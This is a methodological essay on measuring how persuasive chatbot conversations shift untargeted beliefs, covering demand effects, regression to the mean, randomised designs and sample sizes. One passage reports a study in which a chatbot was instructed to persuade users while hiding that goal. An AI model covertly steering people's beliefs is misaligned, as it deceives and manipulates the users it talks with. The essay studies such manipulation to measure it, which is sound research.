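*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of prediction on the same people. The 54 participants filled in questionnaires about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, and a chatbot interviewed them about their reasons. The chatbot built a network of the ideas each person mentioned, with arrows from each idea to the ones they thought it affected, and used gaps in the network to choose its next question. If someone had mentioned privacy but not connected it to their opinion on cameras, the chatbot might ask how privacy affected their support for them.

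Language models then read the interviews and predicted each person's current beliefs, such as whether they thought more reliable technology would increase support for cameras. The models also predicted how each person's answers would change in a new situation. For example, participants rated how much they would support cameras if the footage were kept for only two days, and how much reasons such as privacy and freedom would then matter. As a benchmark, the researchers asked 13 people the same questions again two weeks later and measured how well each person's two sets of answers matched.

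| | Current beliefs | Hypothetical changes |
|---|---|---|
| People's own answers two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Best model | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 65.8% | 58.2% |

The best model scored 7 points below people's own consistency when predicting current beliefs and 17 points below it when predicting changes. Longer interviews raised accuracy on current beliefs by about 5 points, with wide margins of error, and made almost no difference to predictions of change. The models had the most trouble predicting whether an opinion would change at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o got this right only 49% of the time, but it got the direction of change right 89% of the time.

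Interviews on one topic were also little help in predicting belief changes on another. GPT-4o predicted 63% of hypothetical changes correctly from the person's interview on the same topic, 45% from their interview on a different topic, and 40% from demographics alone. If one outlook shaped a person's views on all three policies, an interview about healthcare should have been more useful for predicting their views on cameras. Perhaps no such outlook exists for these policies, or GPT-4o failed to detect it.

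These results don't establish spillover. Someone who supports cameras only if the footage is soon deleted can give two different answers without changing any belief, as in Coppock and Green's question about religious employers. The scores also come from language models that read the interviews, so they don't show whether calculations on the personal networks would have predicted the answers better.

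### Why one kind of prediction doesn't give the other

In the hypothetical town of 100 people, views on abortion predicted views on the death penalty well, but residents who changed their view on abortion did not change their view on the death penalty. A model that relied on the pattern would predict that the 20 residents who became pro-choice now oppose the death penalty. It would be right about only 4 of them, down from 16 before the conversation.

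In causal inference, P(B given A) is the probability of B among people who already believe A, while P(B given do(A)) is the probability of B if something from outside, such as a chatbot, makes people believe A. In the town, 80% of pro-choice residents oppose the death penalty, but if a chatbot made everyone pro-choice, only 50% of residents would oppose it. Researchers can estimate the first probability from votes on a debate website, but to estimate the second they need further assumptions about why the beliefs go together. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how beliefs change over time.

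PersuasionTrace makes such an assumption when it treats estimated survey answers as a guide to how beliefs change. If the network leaves out a common cause of two beliefs, such as party loyalty, it may predict spillover that doesn't happen. It may also miss spillover among people who connect two beliefs in opposite ways, because those links would cancel out in a network for the average American.

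The assumption isn't hopeless, since Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt's survey network did help to predict which attitudes would change most.

The two kinds of prediction are easy to confuse when a language model plays a person. *Beyond Demographics* (2024) reports that demographic details alone did not make the model's opinions match those of the real person it was imitating. When the researchers also gave it that person's opinion on one topic, its opinions moved closer to the person's on nearby topics in a belief network, but not on distant ones. The person's beliefs stayed the same throughout. The model had only received a clue about what they already were, though the result looks like change spreading through a network.

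## What it would take to tell the models apart

An untargeted belief can change after a conversation for reasons that have little to do with how beliefs are connected. People may give the answers they think the researchers want, or try to make their answers fit together. Unusually high ratings tend to be lower when people are asked again, and an average can hide which beliefs changed. Researchers have to account for these problems before they can choose between the three models.

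### Guessing what the researchers want

Someone who has heard a chatbot argue against one conspiracy theory can guess that the researchers hope she will doubt others too. Changing her answers to help them would be what psychologists call a *demand effect*. An ordinary control group, whose members talk about cats and dogs instead, doesn't remove this effect because they have less reason to make that guess.

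Direct tests usually find that demand effects are small. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them the hypothesis. Knowing the hypothesis did not change the results, and even paying people to respond as the researchers expected had no consistent effect.

Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, also checked whether participants had registered what they were told about the hypothesis. In one experiment, people divided a dollar with a stranger. Of those who read that the researchers expected larger gifts, 57% later identified this as the hypothesis, compared with 14% of the control group. But the group that read this gave only 35 cents on average, compared with 32 in the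 control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all three experiments, telling participants that the researchers expected higher answers raised their answers by about 0.04 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.13). Woodley and colleagues conclude that demand effects in studies like these are unlikely to exceed 0.20 standard deviations.

That is reassuring about the focal belief in the 2024 conspiracy experiment, which changed by 1.15 standard deviations, but much less so about the spillover, which was 0.21. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) estimated limits on demand effects in 11 common tasks, and the limits averaged 0.13. The hints in the three experiments by Woodley and colleagues also changed only about a third of participants' guesses about the researchers' aim. If a hint works only by changing the guess,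 its effect on the people whose guess changed would be about three times as large, or 0.12, and could be as high as 0.4. Eight minutes of argument probably reveal the researchers' aim to far more than a third of participants.

Chatbot experiments give mixed evidence on whether people change their answers to please researchers. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who received no disclosure, but by only 6.3 among those who had read the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and to hide that goal. If people were eager to please, those who read the instructions should have moved further. But they had learned what a campaign wanted, which may not be what they thought the researchers wanted. In the experiment on antisemitic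 theories, by contrast, a warning that contained no evidence lowered belief in the focal theory by about 4 points, or 0.18 standard deviations. Some of that drop may be a sincere change of mind, but it is close to the size of the spillover that researchers are trying to explain.

Researchers could create experimenter demand on purpose, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth did. They would tell some participants that they expect belief in other theories to fall, and others that they expect it to rise. If the two groups give nearly the same answers, demand can't explain much of the spillover. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the recent evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design is normally enough, and that limits estimated this way work well where doubts remain.

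The other remedy is a disguised follow-up. Walter's follow-up on Ukraine used a different account name, a new layout and colours, and unrelated questions, and seven in ten people took part. Nobody seems to have used this method to measure spillover between conspiracy theories, but it would suit that purpose well.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* defends its follow-ups by pointing to the delay of a month or two. That may not be enough, because a new survey about conspiracies from the same researchers could remind participants of the original aim. Disguising the follow-up makes this less likely but loses participants. With Walter's return rate, a study must start with about 1.4 times as many people as it needs at the end, and those who return may differ from those who don't.

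### Wanting to answer consistently

People who remember their first rating may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make any effect look smaller. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this with 13,163 Americans and six well-known experiments. They asked some people for their opinion before and after the treatment, and others only after. Asking twice made the measured effects about 20% smaller (95% interval 12% to 29%). Putting more questions between the two ratings did not reduce this difference.

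Memory limits how consistent people can be. In the three experiments where Jordan and colleagues checked, about 30% of participants changed their answer, and half of those said their opinion had stayed the same.

If asking twice shrinks every effect by the same fraction, the spillover ratio doesn't change. But asking twice may shrink the effects on untargeted beliefs more, because someone who has heard no argument about the Moon landings may see no reason to give a different number the second time.

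People may also want their answers to be consistent, which would make spillover look larger. A control group doesn't fully solve this, because it can't show how the questionnaire affects someone who has just changed her mind. Suppose a woman lowers her rating of the election-fraud theory from 64 to 47. The next question is about government drug dealing, and she lowers that rating too because the two answers would look inconsistent otherwise. She may believe her new rating, but without the questionnaire she might never have thought about drug dealing.

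Researchers could test whether the questionnaire contributes to spillover by randomizing the order of the questions. Half of the participants would rate the focal belief first, and the other half would rate it after all the untargeted beliefs. A larger spillover in the first group would suggest that the questionnaire does contribute. Researchers could also hold a question back until the end. Mummolo and Peterson describe a study of political messages by Druckman and Leeper that asked a key question only in its final survey, so that participants would not feel they had to keep a stable opinion.

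### Beliefs that start high

Regression to the mean is easier to deal with, but it can be as large as the spillover itself. If everybody's average stays the same, the expected fall without any persuasion is:

expected fall = (1 − r) × (first rating − average rating)

Here r is the correlation between the first and second ratings, assuming both are equally spread out. In the 2024 study, the theories participants believed had first ratings of about 78, while the whole list averaged 39. In the control group, ratings of the believed theories fell by 3.3 points while the overall average rose by 1.6, a relative fall of 4.9. That implies an r of about 0.87.

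A control group removes this error from the average effect, but not from analyses that compare people who changed more with people who changed less, such as the persistence analysis in the Kirk study. For those analyses, researchers can collect two ratings before the conversation and use one to select the beliefs and the other as the starting point.

Even with a control group, the 2024 comparison between focal and untargeted theories was uneven. Participants chose a focal theory they believed, but their belief in many of the untargeted theories started too low to fall much.

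### Averages that hide which beliefs changed

Averages are useful because the noise in individual ratings partly cancels out. In the 2024 study, the average correlation between ratings of two theories was about 0.375, so the standard deviation across people of the 14-theory average is about 65% of that of a single rating. If ratings of all 14 theories fall equally, researchers need fewer than half as many participants to detect the fall in the average as to detect it in one theory.

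If belief falls in only a few theories, an average hides the pattern that distinguishes the models. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the persuaded group scored an average of 3.3 points lower across five general statements, or about 17 points in total. The chatbot had lowered belief in the focal theory by only 7.5 points, so belief in at least three of the five statements must have fallen, unless belief in one of them fell further than belief in the focal theory did.

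One of the statements was that the government carries out or permits terrorism on its own soil and hides its involvement, which is close to some theories about Kirk's death. Another was that organisations deliberately spread diseases. If beliefs form a network, belief in the terrorism statement should fall more. Reporting the change in each belief alongside the average would show whether it did, and researchers could avoid picking out chance results by predicting the order of the changes in advance.

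### Randomising which belief the chatbot argues against

To tell the models apart, a study could have everyone rate the same beliefs before and after the conversation, with a computer randomly choosing which belief the chatbot argues against. Each belief would then be the target for some participants but not others. A control group would talk about something else. Coppock and Green did something similar with their four newspaper columns, but on issues that were only weakly related.

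The result is a table with a row for each belief the chatbot targets and a column for each belief that participants rate. The diagonal contains the focal effects, and every other cell contains a spillover. With 15 beliefs there are 15 × 14 = 210 spillovers, one for each ordered pair.

A smaller version with four theories shows what each model predicts. Two are about aliens (the Roswell crash and the bodies at Area 51) and two about assassinations (John F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King). The numbers are made up, and each is a change in points minus the control group's change.

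| Model | Chatbot argues against | Roswell | Area 51 | Kennedy | King |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | Roswell | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Area 51 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Kennedy | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| | King | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| General outlook | Roswell | −10 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| | Area 51 | −1 | −10 | −3 | −2 |
| | Kennedy | −2 | −4 | −10 | −4 |
| | King | −1 | −2 | −3 | −10 |
| Belief network | Roswell | −10 | −5 | −1 | −1 |
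| | Area 51 | −4 | −10 | −1 | −1 |
| | Kennedy | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 |
| | King | −1 | −1 | −5 | −10 |

In the general-outlook table, the four theories have loadings of 1, 2, 3 and 2. The debate about Kennedy lowers the outlook by two units, and each of the other debates lowers it by one. Each spillover equals the fall in outlook multiplied by the affected theory's loading. The same calculation gives part of each focal effect, and the rest is specific to the debated theory.

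This gives an exact test of whether a single outlook causes all the spillover. If it does, two products must be equal. The first is the effect of the Roswell debate on Area 51 times the effect of the Kennedy debate on King. The second is the effect of the Roswell debate on King times the effect of the Kennedy debate on Area 51. In the outlook table, both products are 2 × 4 = 8. In the network table, the first is 5 × 4 = 20 and the second is 1 × 1 = 1.

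Multiplying noisy estimates adds more noise, so a simpler comparison would be more practical with real data. For each theory, researchers can compare the effect of debating its partner with the average effect of debating the two theories in the other pair. Averaged over all four theories, the difference is 3.5 points in the network table and about 0.1 in the outlook table. Under the outlook model, the difference would be exactly zero if every debate lowered the outlook equally.

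### Randomising where the argument enters

A network with a hub, such as the belief that officials routinely cover things up, would also pass the product test. Researchers therefore need to randomise a second feature, the chatbot's argument. As in the earlier worked example, the chatbot could dispute a specific piece of evidence (such as a video), present evidence against the claim itself, or argue that people can trust institutions.

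Researchers can tell the two models apart by presenting evidence against the claim itself. The effect should reach other beliefs if they are connected through a hub, but not if they only share a general outlook. Participants should also rate their trust in institutions each time, so that researchers can see whether it changed.

This only works if the chatbot keeps to its assigned argument. Researchers could have a second language model check each message before participants see it. Removing conversations where the chatbot strayed would be riskier, because suspicious participants may be more likely to raise other topics. If so, removing their conversations would make the groups no longer comparable.

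Even this design can't always distinguish the models. In their supplement, Coppock and Green consider a belief system that changes over time, in which a message changes one attitude, that attitude changes the person's ideology, and the ideology then changes another attitude. An outlook that responds to individual beliefs in this way would behave like a hub, so the experiment would give the same results for either one.

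### How many people it would take

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect between two groups of equal size, researchers need approximately:

people per group = 15.7 × (1 − r²) / d²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. As before, r is the correlation between the first and second ratings, or zero if there is no first rating.

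| Effect (d) | People per group, no first rating | People per group, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 (focal belief in the 2024 study) | 12 | 5 |
| 0.21 (average spillover in the 2024 study) | 356 | 128 |
| 0.14 (general beliefs in the Kirk follow-up) | 801 | 288 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 2,260 |

An r of 0.8 is realistic. It makes the margin of error 40% smaller, and a first rating reduced the margin by 31% to 48% in the experiments by Jordan and colleagues that compared separate groups. The first rating is worth collecting even though it shrinks effects. If asking twice turns a true effect of 0.05 into a measured effect of 0.04, researchers need about 3,530 people per group, far fewer than the 6,280 they would need without a first rating.

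Given these numbers, most existing studies could not have detected small, graded spillovers. The 2024 study had about 460 people in its persuaded group and 310 in its control group, enough to detect an average spillover of about 0.12. But only about 56 people in the persuaded group would have debated Kennedy's assassination with the persuasive chatbot. With so few, the study could reliably detect an effect on any single other theory only if it were at least about 0.24, which is more than the average spillover in the whole study. The Kirk follow-up, which had no earlier ratings of the general statements, had only about half the people it needed to detect an effect of the size it found.

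Studies of demand effects have the same problem. With about 250 people per group, each experiment by Woodley and colleagues could reliably detect only demand effects of about 0.25 or larger, and the spillovers that demand might explain are smaller than that. Pooling the three experiments helps, but it does not rule out an effect of 0.1.

Filling in the whole table for 15 beliefs would take about 36,000 people, with 2,260 in the control group and in each of the 15 persuaded groups. Every persuaded group is compared with the same control group, so a larger control group would allow smaller persuaded groups and reduce the total to about 27,000. But with 210 tests, about ten would be significant by chance even if there were no spillover. A strict correction for this would raise the total to about 70,000, nearly as many as the 76,977 participants in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational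 AI*.

Testing the pattern takes far fewer people than measuring every cell. Suppose that in the study with four theories, debating one theory lowers belief in its partner by 0.10 standard deviations and belief in each theory of the other pair by 0.02. Every participant contributes to the comparison, so with r = 0.8, about 660 people in total would be enough to detect the difference of 0.08. Repeating the test separately for each of the three kinds of argument would take about 2,000.

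That study would show whether beliefs in related theories change together more than beliefs in unrelated ones do. Telling a hub from a general outlook takes more people, because researchers must detect whether evidence against one claim has any effect on belief in others. If that spillover is 0.05 standard deviations, they need 2,260 people in each group.

Recruitment would be harder than these totals suggest. Participants would have to find all four theories at least somewhat plausible, or their ratings would have no room to fall. Selecting such people would cause regression to the mean, but it would affect every group equally because the target is assigned at random.

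### Which description a model of manipulation should use

Researchers who study manipulation by chatbots have to choose a description of beliefs before anyone has run such an experiment. The best choice depends on what they want to know.

A single rating is enough to measure the effect on the focal belief. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a rating of the policy to test whether disclosure makes a chatbot less persuasive. A label that only identified the chatbot as AI made almost no difference, and support still rose by 13.1 points. A single rating is also quick to collect and easy to compare across studies, and a small sample is enough to measure a large change.

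Researchers can also ask for the same rating after every message. Moore and colleagues did this and found that the participants who changed their minds most did so early in the conversation, then drifted partway back. Repeating the rating shows when persuasion happens, and researchers don't have to measure another belief. However, Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions may make people stick to their answers.

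Measuring only the focal belief misses changes in other beliefs. In the worked example, all three arguments lowered the focal belief by 17 points, but one lowered the untargeted belief by even more. A company that monitored only the focal belief would treat the three arguments as equally harmful.

Researchers can record such changes without assuming how they are connected by asking people to rate a list of beliefs. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, people who saw the full disclosure rated the conversation as more manipulative than people who saw only the AI label. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. Asking only about the policy would have missed these differences. Each participant can rate many beliefs, so a longer list takes more time but not necessarily more people. However, it also produces more chance results and gives people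 more answers to keep consistent. Even a long list can only record changes in the beliefs researchers thought to include.

Unlike a list, a network can represent how a change in one belief later affects another. Suppose a chatbot talks to a man about postal delays and leaves him with less trust in election officials. A week later, he reads that fraud decided an election. A list that includes trust in officials would register the earlier drop, but not how it affects his response to the fraud claim. A network can also predict the effect of an argument that no one has tested.

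To do this, a network must specify which beliefs affect which others, and how strongly. Fifteen beliefs can have up to 210 links. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that building a separate network for each proposition may be impractical at scale and that people may differ in which beliefs matter to them. They would also like the links to change during a conversation, since an argument can change how someone connects two beliefs as well as how strongly they hold each one.

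Researchers could fairly test whether a network is worth this trouble by estimating each description from 14 of the 15 rows in the table of effects and using it to predict the remaining row. The single-number model would predict no change in the untargeted beliefs. A list would predict that each belief changes by its average amount in the other debates. A network could also use survey data on how the beliefs are related, and it would have to predict the missing row better than the list.

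Until a network passes a test like this, a list of ratings that includes trust in institutions is the safer way to measure manipulation. But simulating participants requires some rule for how beliefs change, because the simulator has to produce new ratings itself.
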